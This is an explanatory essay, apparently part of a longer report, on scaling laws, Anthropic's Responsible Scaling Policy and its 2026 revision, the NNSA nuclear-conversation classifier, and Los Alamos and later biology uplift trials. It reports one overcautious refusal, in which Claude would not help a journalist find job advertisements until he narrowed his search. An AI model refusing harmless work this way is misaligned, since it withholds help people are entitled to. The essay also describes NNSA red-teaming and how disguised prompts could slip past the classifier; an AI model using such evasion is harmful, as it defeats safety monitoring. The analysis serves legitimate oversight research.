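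Researchers have since disagreed about what went wrong in 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed how the earlier group had lowered the learning rate during training. In 2024 Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song attributed most of the discrepancy to leaving embeddings out of the parameter count, combined with the small size of the models. Embeddings make up nearly a third of a typical 12-layer model of that period but well under 1 per cent of GPT-3, so omitting them distorts the results mainly for small models and changes the slope of the fitted line. If Pearce and Song are right, this omission, which had made the curves tidier, was also a main reason the 2020 advice was wrong.

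Later work kept the power law but changed its numbers. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey published in October 2026, still explains the 2020 laws and notes that each doubling of a model's size or data lowers the loss by only a few per cent. Companies often ignore the Chinchilla rule, though, because it minimises only the cost of training, and they also have to pay to run the model. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on nearly 1,900 tokens of text per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

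Growth in computing power also no longer fully explains how fast models improve. METR's study of Anthropic, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found that the company's benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the change to the company's use of AI in its own research. The 2020 scaling laws hold the training method fixed, so they could not have predicted this acceleration.

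### From a curve to a safety policy

A company that can predict its next model's loss knows the model will be better before paying to train it. Anthropic's founders expected scale to bring dangerous abilities as well, and wanted safeguards to be ready first. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* credits as the first policy of its kind published by any company.

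The original policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. Each level had a threshold, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon, and a set of required safeguards. If a model was about to pass a threshold before Anthropic had the safeguards, the company would pause.

Anthropic used scaling laws to decide when to test its models. It promised to test them every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", meaning computing adjusted for improvements in training methods. It also promised to set its warning tests to go off early, when a model would still need six times the effective compute to become dangerous. Under the 2020 scaling law, a sixfold increase in computing lowers a model's loss, or average error, by about 9 per cent. The policy therefore assumed that a model could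 not go from harmless to dangerous while its loss fell by that much.

Physics was only one source of the policy. Its safety levels came from biology, and Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, for key insights.

The policy also created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, and its first two holders were the physicists who had led the scaling paper. Kaplan succeeded McCandlish in October 2024, according to an unpublished Wikipedia article, *Draft:Sam McCandlish*. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the officer approves relevant decisions about training and release, checks major contracts against the policy, handles reports that the company has broken it, and interprets it when its meaning is in doubt. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If the argument relies heavily on what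 competitors are doing, the board and a separate trust must also approve the assessment.

Both men also held senior technical jobs, McCandlish as chief technology officer and Kaplan as chief science officer. They understood the models very well, but they were judging work they helped to lead. Weapons-laboratory directors assess their own products too, but rival laboratories check their work and the law protects directors who report bad news. Anthropic's policy gives staff some protection by banning retaliation against people who report a breach and sending complaints about the officer to at least one board member.

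### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Pruet remarked that nobody could predict the effects of ten times more computing. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 paper by Deep Ganguli and colleagues, including Anthropic founders Kaplan and Amodei, made much the same point. In one of its examples, adding three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 with up to 13 billion parameters got fewer than one sum in ten right, while the version with 175 billion got about 80 per cent right, a jump that the loss curve does not show.

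Later in 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. If abilities appear in this way, a company's model could pass every test at one size, and its next, larger model could fail badly.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the jumps come largely from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. As the model's accuracy on each token rises steadily, its score rises like this:

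| Accuracy on each token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A researcher who saw only the right-hand column would report a sudden new ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, many of the jumps became smooth curves. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities on one large collection of tests appeared under two ways of scoring.

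This is a good reply to the claim that jumps are inherently unpredictable, and it suggests that testers can measure the individual steps. It is less reassuring about safety, because a person making a pathogen needs the whole procedure to work, so the right-hand column may be the one that matters. To forecast it, testers would need to know what the steps are and how accuracy on each improves with scale.

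OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 supports both sides. In its 2023 technical report, the company said it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems. But on another task, judging whether a bet was wise regardless of its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, and GPT-4 abruptly reversed the trend.

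#### How jumps can add up to a smooth curve

A group of mostly physicists at MIT has suggested how a model's loss could fall smoothly while its abilities appear suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Eric Michaud, Ziming Liu, Uzay Girit and Max Tegmark propose that a model learns many separate skills, the most useful first, and each more or less all at once. If some skills are needed far more often than others, the average error can still fall as a power law.

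Suppose the second most common skill is needed a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on. A model that has mastered the top ten skills will still fail in about 6 per cent of cases, and one that has mastered the top hundred will fail in about 0.6 per cent. The model acquires each skill suddenly, but mastering ten times as many skills cuts its error rate to about a tenth, so a plot of error rate against number of skills is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

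The group first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each input was a string of bits, some of which identified the subtask. The network had to determine whether the sum of a particular three of the other bits was odd or even. The researchers made some subtasks much more common than others and trained simple networks of different sizes. On each subtask the error stayed high and then dropped abruptly, and larger networks learned more subtasks. The average error over all 500 subtasks followed a power law.

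They then looked for separate skills inside a small language model. For many tokens that the model predicted well, they calculated how its parameters would have to change to improve the prediction further, and grouped the tokens that required similar changes. Some groups matched recognizable skills, such as continuing a number sequence or placing line breaks in text with lines of fixed length.

The artificial problem is weak evidence about language because the researchers built it out of separate skills. In the real models, some predictions improved suddenly and others gradually. The group's explanation, that a prediction may depend on several skills, is reasonable but makes the theory harder to refute. If the theory is even roughly right, average loss is a poor way to detect dangerous new skills. In the example above, the ninetieth skill matters in fewer than one case in 10,000, so a model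 could learn it with almost no change in average loss, even if that skill made the model dangerous.

#### What happened to the buffer

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. In stockpile stewardship terms, the company had chosen a margin without being able to calculate the uncertainty. It thought the risk was minimal because models' abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need proper predictions later.

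If test results are clear, a company can test often enough to catch an ability instead of forecasting it, as defenders of the policy can argue. But the results were increasingly unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

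### The 2026 policy

Two weeks later the company replaced the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to stop training whenever a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would determine the pace of development.

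The version in force since July lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and publicly grade itself on a set of safety goals. Part of the old pledge remains. If Anthropic has or is about to have a very capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

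GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place promises it would not follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited Anthropic for announcing the change in advance but argued that it had broken promises people had relied on.

The best defence of such changes was published before this one. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compares companies' safety commitments to the first release of a software product, which its makers expect to improve as they find faults. Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company, where, by Mowshowitz's account, he argued for the new version. His comparison justifies changing a threshold that nobody can measure,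 but it is a weaker justification for dropping the pause, because Anthropic's main reason for that was competition, which it could have foreseen in 2023.

Scaling laws still have a place in the policy. One threshold is a doubling in the rate of AI progress that automating research could plausibly explain. Anthropic measures its overall progress on the same logarithmic scale as the physicists' scaling laws. In its example, computing grows threefold in a year and training methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in total. Doubling that rate means an 81-fold gain in a year, not 18-fold, because the gains multiply and two ordinary years give 9 × 9. By the 2020 law, a ninefold gain lowers the loss by about 10 per cent and an 81-fold gain by about 20 per cent.

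Even this broad measure proved hard to interpret in time. In August Anthropic reported that the acceleration was less than twofold. METR, which saw the confidential version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

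On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner also found that the company had added a passage to its prospectus that month admitting that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards. Outsiders had done no better. Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

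Acting on a forecast makes sense here, because by the time an acceleration shows up in benchmark scores, the research behind it is finished. But outsiders cannot check this forecast, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence from what METR could publish. McCandlish, who now leads much of the company's safety work, defended the decision in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it made METR's work harder to verify, but said that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster.

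At the end of November, Amodei announced in a post that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In the same post, he recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. Anthropic had also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Because the policy no longer requires a pause, these delays depend on the judgment of the people in charge.

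### Physicists in other jobs

Several physicists work in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Adam Jermyn studied the physics of stars before he joined Anthropic's interpretability team. Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist, co-founded the research group Simplex with the neuroscientist Adam Shai. In 2024 they and their colleagues calculated the geometric pattern that should form inside a small model if it kept track of a hidden process behind its data, and then found that pattern. Theoretical physicists are trained to look for this kind of test, though most models are too complicated for anyone to make such a prediction.

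AI companies also hire physicists to do physics. Axios' *OpenAI hires black hole physicist in broader science push* describes Alex Lupsasca, who joined OpenAI's science team while remaining a professor at Vanderbilt University. He helps direct research in theoretical physics and guides how models handle long scientific problems. He needs his knowledge of black holes for this work, whereas Kaplan didn't need to know about holography to fit a line to language-model losses. Lupsasca's work is not safety research, and its success could make safety harder. Anthropic's policy lists energy and weapons development among the fields in which AI that greatly speeds up research could threaten international security, and a model that gets better at theoretical physics may get better at those too.

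### A precedent from economics

Physicists have moved into other fields before. In the 1990s, some began applying statistical physics to markets and incomes, and called this work econophysics. They especially favored power laws, which describe, for example, how often share prices make very large moves.

In 2006 the economists Mauro Gallegati, Steve Keen, Thomas Lux and Paul Ormerod published *Worrying trends in econophysics*. They were sympathetic to the field and credited it with useful findings about financial markets, but they complained that many econophysicists did not know what economists had already done, resisted more rigorous statistics, and expected to find universal laws where there might be none. They also objected to some of the models. One popular type has people exchange a fixed amount of money at random, as gas molecules exchange energy when they collide, and so ignores the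 fact that economies produce things.

The physicist Joseph McCauley replied in the same journal that he and his colleagues had already made many of these criticisms. He partly disagreed with the proposed remedy. He saw little for physicists to learn from standard economic theory, because he thought market data contradicted it.

The complaint about ignorance does not fit the scaling paper well, because Kaplan and McCandlish worked with experienced machine-learning engineers at OpenAI and cited the Baidu work. The complaint about universal laws fits better, because the paper's exponents became general advice on how to spend very large sums, and that advice was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues had, however, cautioned that some of their constants depended on how they divided text into tokens and had no fundamental meaning.

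DeepMind corrected the 2020 scaling-laws paper within about two years because the paper gave its method and results in enough detail for a competitor to challenge them. Critics of econophysicists could likewise check their claims against the market data. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the forecast behind the company's November decision in this way.

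## Weapons specialists: the NNSA nuclear classifier and the biology tests

Judging whether a model's answer to a question about a weapon is correct, secret or useful takes someone who knows the weapon. Most such people work for governments and aren't allowed to discuss what they know, so AI companies have turned to government institutions for help. Anthropic worked with the NNSA to test what Claude knows about nuclear weapons and to build a filter for dangerous conversations. OpenAI worked with Los Alamos to see how much ChatGPT helps beginners in a biology laboratory.

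### Building the nuclear classifier

NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude in a top-secret setting in April 2024. They tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme running until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic did not disclose the findings because they were sensitive.

Anthropic could hardly have done this testing alone, because a good test question about weapon design may contain a secret, and so may a correct answer. The US Atomic Energy Act goes further than ordinary secrecy rules by treating information about nuclear-weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* argues that this law could plausibly cover an AI model's output. An Anthropic engineer without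 a clearance who got a real design secret out of Claude would probably not recognise it, and might have no right to keep a copy.

After about a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic began work on a safeguard. The NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators that distinguish conversations about developing a weapon from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and wrote it at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams then turned the list into a classifier that sorts conversations as they happen, much as a spam filter sorts email.

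The classifier was harder to check than to build. Anthropic and the NNSA tested it on invented conversations instead of having weapons experts mark its mistakes on real ones, because Anthropic had a duty to protect its users' data and the NNSA could not show Anthropic the classified knowledge behind its judgments. The NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more (300, according to CDO Magazine, 2025), some concerning and some harmless. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the scores to the NNSA, whose staff checked that they matched the right labels. Anthropic then revised the classifier and repeated the process.

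This was a sensible compromise, but it kept useful information from each side. The NNSA could tell Anthropic that a score was wrong but was not always free to explain why. Its experts also never saw how real users ask about nuclear subjects, which matters because invented test questions tend to be clearer than real ones.

Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). By then it was running experimentally on some of Claude's traffic. Anthropic also offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

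### What the test figures imply

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful test prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. It did not say how many prompts of each kind there were, but the three figures determine the mix. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, the overall error rate of 3.8 per cent must equal the 5.2 per cent miss rate multiplied by the harmful share:

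harmful share = 3.8 / 52 × 10 ≈ 0.73

About 73 per cent of the roughly 300 test prompts were therefore harmful, or about 220, which leaves about 80 harmless ones. The classifier missed 11 or 12 of the harmful prompts.

Eighty invented prompts are too few to establish that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, which is what Anthropic took the result to suggest. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless conversations would have a 45 per cent chance of flagging none of the 80, and one that wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent would have a one in twenty chance.

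The mix matters even more. In real use, nearly everyone who talks to Claude is harmless. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, so that 10 million conversations include 100 harmful ones, and that the classifier catches 95 of them. The usefulness of a flag then depends almost entirely on how often the classifier is wrong about everyone else:

| Harmless conversations flagged by mistake | False alarms | Real cases caught | Flags that are real |
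|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 95 | about 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 95 | about 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 95 | about 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 95 | about 1 in 2 |

All four rates are assumptions, and Anthropic has published no rate for real traffic. The first row is probably too pessimistic, because most conversations are about recipes or computer code, which are easy to classify as harmless. If only one conversation in 1,000 touched on nuclear topics, and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of those and no others, there would be about 100 false alarms instead of 100,000. But a small test isn't enough to distinguish these cases. To show with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 0.001 per cent, Anthropic would need to run the classifier on about 300,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm, far more than NNSA staff could check by hand.

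In real use, the classifier did raise false alarms. After events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second step it calls hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together and so has more context.

The episode shows a limit of synthetic testing that a larger test would not remove. Nobody can write test prompts about a crisis that has not happened yet, and when one happens, thousands of harmless people ask about nuclear weapons in the same week. False alarms will therefore come in bursts, when reviewers are busiest.

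A second step can help a great deal. Suppose that, in the table's first row, it clears 99 per cent of the false alarms but also discards 10 per cent of the real cases. That leaves about 1,000 false alarms and 85 real cases, or one real case in every 13 alarms, which a small team could investigate. But Anthropic has not said how many real cases the second step discards, and it might also clear a person who surrounded a serious question with talk of the news.

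Anthropic cited its own red team's work as evidence that the classifier catches real threats. Some red-team members, unaware that the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts, which the classifier flagged. This is better than a test in which everyone knows about the classifier. Still, a red-teamer trying to write an alarming prompt is likely to write something similar to the synthetic ones, while someone with a real plan has good reason to make their prompts look ordinary.

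### "Security theater"

Heidy Khlaaf is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that is often critical of large technology companies. According to the institute, she considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon both a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier serves no purpose.

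Khlaaf's background is in nuclear safety, which is mainly about preventing accidents at reactors and similar plants and is a different speciality from weapon design. It still gives her good reason to ask how anyone established that a risk existed before claiming to have reduced it. She has also worked as a safety engineer at OpenAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

Her argument is most persuasive on the red-teaming. If NNSA testers failed to get anything dangerous out of Claude, the safeguards may have worked, or Claude may not have had any dangerous information to reveal. The two explanations have very different implications for the next model, and because the findings are secret, the public can't tell which is right.

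The argument is weaker against the classifier, which also looks at what the user asks. Someone who spends a week trying to learn how to make a nuclear weapon is worth knowing about even if every answer they get is useless. However, a government with a serious weapons programme has its own physicists and is unlikely to take its questions to an American company, so the classifier will mostly catch amateurs.

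A model also may not need to have read secrets to produce them. Pruet and colleagues worried that AI might work them out from published physics. According to Princeton CITP, a Princeton undergraduate named John Aristotle Phillips designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information, and the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. By all accounts he was not an outstanding student. Today's models are much better at physics than he was, so the absence of secret documents from their training data is less reassuring than it was in 2025.

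Khlaaf separately criticised Anthropic's claims about its models' ability to find flaws in software. According to AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she noted that the company gave no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing tools. Her point about false-positive rates also applies to the nuclear classifier's results on real traffic. Anthropic gave a rate for its synthetic test, but for real traffic it said only that the classifier "still performed well".

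The AI Now Institute reports that in November 2026 she was still urging the AI safety debate to use the established field of risk assessment, which has its own standards and techniques. A risk assessor would probably start by asking who might want a nuclear weapon and what stops them. The obstacle for almost everyone is getting the nuclear material, which is scarce and closely guarded, and which no chatbot can supply. This seems a better argument against the classifier's importance than the one about training data, but it is no reason to go without a cheap safeguard.

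### Why judging the text takes a specialist

Sociologists have long disputed how much of weapon-making people can learn from text. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that designers rely heavily on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job and can't fully write down. They interviewed designers at the American laboratories, who described years of learning beside experienced colleagues before they could judge when to trust a calculation. MacKenzie and Spinardi also found that later nuclear programmes generally took at least as long as the Manhattan Project, even though their scientists knew a bomb was possible and Soviet scientists had detailed information from spies. They concluded that if the last designers retired without training successors, the weapons might have to be partly reinvented.

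Phillips's paper design and an experiment at Livermore in the 1960s look like counterexamples, but they suggest only that a clever newcomer can produce a plausible design. At Livermore, the laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from the open literature, and experts found the result credible. Neither Phillips nor the young physicists had to build anything, so the two cases don't show how hard it would be for a newcomer to turn a design into a weapon that works, which is where MacKenzie and Spinardi thought most of the tacit knowledge lay.

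If they are right, how alarming a text looks is a poor guide to how much it helps. An ordinary reader would flag a vivid essay about a bomb, though it may contain only what is in every large library. The same reader would let through a dull question about workshop practice, even if it concerned exactly the step that defeats most beginners. People who have done the work know where others get stuck, and the NNSA could contribute this knowledge, which Anthropic's engineers could not get from reading.

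The list of indicators may not capture that knowledge. The most telling signs may be classified, in which case the NNSA had to leave them out or describe them vaguely. The specialists' contribution is traceable because the classifier relies on their list and their checking of labels, but outsiders can't compare the list with what an uncleared nuclear physicist would have written. The job required access to classified information as much as skill, because only people who knew the secrets could say which indicators were safe to share.

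Part of what MacKenzie and Spinardi described in theory is happening at Los Alamos and Livermore as the last designers with experience of test explosions retire.

A language model complicates their argument because, unlike a book, it can respond to a beginner's mistakes as they happen. It might therefore pass on some of what used to require a teacher. Researchers can't test this by having amateurs build nuclear weapons, but in biology they can use a harmless procedure that requires similar skills.

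### The Los Alamos laboratory trial

Skill is also a more important barrier in biology than in any other weapons field. Governments can control the metal needed for a nuclear weapon, but germs are abundant in nature and grow by themselves. A beginner with correct written instructions might still fail because they do not know how to handle the equipment or recognize when a step has gone wrong.

On 10 July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a trial of GPT-4o's usefulness in laboratory work. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) noted that earlier experiments had found that GPT-4 gave people a "mild uplift" in finding information that could help to create a biological threat. (Uplift is the ability a person gains from an AI model beyond what their existing tools provide.) Those experiments used only written answers, and OpenAI (2024) pointed out that describing a laboratory measurement is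 much easier than carrying it out with real samples. It planned to have experts and novices do harmless tasks with help from GPT-4o, which could interpret camera images and talk, and the two organisations would measure how much the model improved their work. In Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024), Tejal Patwardhan, a technical lead on OpenAI's Preparedness team, welcomed the chance to test the model in a setting where scientists would use it.

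The published trial was more modest than the plan. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) report on ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned five to use the internet alone and five to use the internet plus ChatGPT o1, a text-based model. The four authors included Nick Generous, who had written the Los Alamos paper on AI and security with Pruet.

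The task took three days. Participants had to insert a gene into a common laboratory strain of bacteria, grow the bacteria, and get them to make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. A mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass, then showed whether an attempt had succeeded. Each participant could try twice.

| Result | Internet only | ChatGPT and internet |
|---|---|---|
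| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Instrument detected proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

ChatGPT's users did better in every row, but with so few people this means very little. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would still give its users a lead at least as large as the one in the first row about a quarter of the time. For each of the other two rows, it would do so half the time. The third row deserves more weight than the paper gives it, because the paper defines success as detecting proinsulin but compares the groups mainly by who finished. One person in each group finished without detecting any.

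If the true success rates were 60 and 80 per cent, as in the second row, the researchers would have needed about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They say that the trial was too small for statistical significance and that its results are only "consistent with" uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory had been less careful in its own newsletter five months earlier. *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) said that the findings showed ways in which AI can raise the skills of novices for both good and malicious purposes.

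The study had two problems besides its size. Experts helped participants who got stuck. A lone criminal could not count on such help, and it narrowed the gap between the groups if people without ChatGPT needed it more. The task was also too easy to reveal much, since most people managed it with the internet alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend making future tasks harder by, for example, limiting the time or mislabelling a sample, so that participants have to work out what went wrong. This is a good idea, because a patient adviser probably helps most with troubleshooting.

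The researchers learned more by watching volunteers use the models. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with video and voice, as OpenAI had planned, but they found it distracting and mostly went back to reading. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. The later text model did not make this mistake, but its answers were so long that volunteers lost time sifting through them. A written test would have missed these problems, because a grader without the machine at hand could give a high score to a fluent description of one that did not exist.

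The red button also gave the researchers an idea for a safeguard. Beginners depend heavily on instructions for particular machines, so a company might have its models refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory equipment. That would slow down malicious beginners, but also every biology student. Because the students are far more numerous, this safeguard has the same base-rate problem as the nuclear classifier.

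Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude from this experience that uplift trials should aim at rich description and drop formal statistical tests, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. Description is valuable for designing safeguards but less useful to a company deciding whether a model has reached a threshold such as OpenAI's "High", which depends on how much the model helps. Their rule for choosing the number of participants also seems doubtful. For a determined adversary who has a 1 per cent chance of giving up after a failure, they suggest about 100 participants, to detect uplift that succeeds about 1 per cent of the time. But with 100 participants and a 1 per cent success rate, a trial would produce no successes more than a third of the time.

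Seventeen months passed between the announcement and the paper. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5, and o1 was a year old. The paper acknowledges that nobody can run such a trial for every new model. It proposes one or more large trials, perhaps by a consortium, to find out exactly where models help, followed by quick computer-based tests built from the results. These tests would depend on an assumption also made in stockpile stewardship, that a new case resembles the old ones closely enough for old measurements to apply.

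The background of the people involved mattered less in the biology tests than in the nuclear work. Los Alamos supplied biologists, instruments, an ethics review and most of the money, but a university could have provided these too, and observing people as they grew harmless bacteria did not require a security clearance.

### What later trials found

A much larger trial had taken place in the summer of 2025, before the Los Alamos paper came out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on 153 beginners who attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. About four people with access to AI models (5.2 per cent) completed the core series, compared with about five (6.6 per cent) of those with only the internet. The AI users did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the researchers estimated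 from the combined results that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.6, includes both a slight hindrance and a substantial help.

These figures fit what MacKenzie and Spinardi would predict, since beginners mostly failed even with clear advice from a model. But the figures come from models of mid-2025 and may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

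Other tests have looked at people who already have the skills. In December 2025 OpenAI published an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard procedure for copying genes, scientists carried them out and reported the results, and the model proposed more. After several rounds the procedure was 79 times as efficient, according to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025). OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* reports that the model introduced a novel mechanism. Because trained people did all the handling, the experiment bears on the danger from a small group with competent technicians but no first-rate scientist, and not on whether a novice could follow instructions.

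Anthropic tried something closer to that situation with Claude Mythos 5.2, in exercises for teams of experts. One was on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another was on rare earths. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from Anthropic's report on the model. Of the 32 participants in the two exercises, 27 said they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model often cited research that was only loosely relevant and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

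The estimate of time saved is based on opinion, since no group did the exercises without the model. Time saved is also an odd measure when the resulting plan probably won't work. Still, it is informative that the model worked fast but showed poor judgment. Judgment about which details matter is close to what MacKenzie and Spinardi meant by tacit knowledge, and the graders could recognise that the model lacked it only because they had some themselves. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the next biological threshold but doubted that these exercises would give advance warning of a model that had.

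### The partnership after 2025

The nuclear classifier depends on a government agency's goodwill. In early 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing every contract with Anthropic and every use of its products, Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge blocked the restrictions, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

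By the autumn, Anthropic was again working with the department that oversees the NNSA. Anthropic's *Partnerships* records that in October the company committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, the federal programme for AI in science. Neither the company nor the NNSA seems to have said publicly whether agency staff still test Claude or have updated the list of indicators.

The classifier runs on Anthropic's own systems, so it can operate without the NNSA. But its indicators came from red-teaming that began with Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024. A newer model may help users in ways the testers never saw, and users will find new ways to ask. If the testing has lapsed, the classifier's 2025 score will become less informative with each model release, and Anthropic may not be able to tell how much less.

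### Specialists on the payroll

AI companies have also been hiring weapons specialists of their own. *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?* (Konrad, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Anthropic was advertising for a "Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives", with a salary of $245,000 to $285,000. The company wanted someone with a doctorate in chemistry, chemical engineering or a similar field, expertise in explosives, chemical weapons or both, and knowledge of radiological weapons such as dirty bombs. The purpose was to stop Claude from helping anyone make these weapons. OpenAI was advertising for a "Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk", who would earn $460,000 or more plus shares and "make decisive calls on technical trade-offs". Google DeepMind had advertised for a biosecurity researcher more than a year earlier.

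The notices alarmed some readers, but Konrad pointed out that the companies already employed former government agents and counter-terrorism experts. When he asked Claude to help him find similar jobs at other companies, it refused until he narrowed his search. This was a false alarm, and a specialist might have told the model's designers that a request for job advertisements doesn't help anyone build a bomb.

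An employee has some advantages over a government partner. They can look at real conversations under the company's privacy rules, which the NNSA could not, and they can change a safeguard the same day. Hiring specialists also works better for chemical and biological expertise than for nuclear expertise, because universities and industry teach much of it openly. However, a new employee lacks current access to classified information, so a chemist who left a defence laboratory five years ago may not know what intelligence agencies have discovered since.

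A policy manager writes rules about what Claude may discuss and advises the people who build its filters, while OpenAI's research lead would oversee the measurement of risk. This difference in duties presumably explains some of the difference in pay. Neither notice shows whom the company hired.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

Seven months later, the role of such specialists at OpenAI came into dispute. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had helped to set up the Los Alamos trial. The reported reason was "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI was preparing a public share offering that could value it at up to $1 trillion, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

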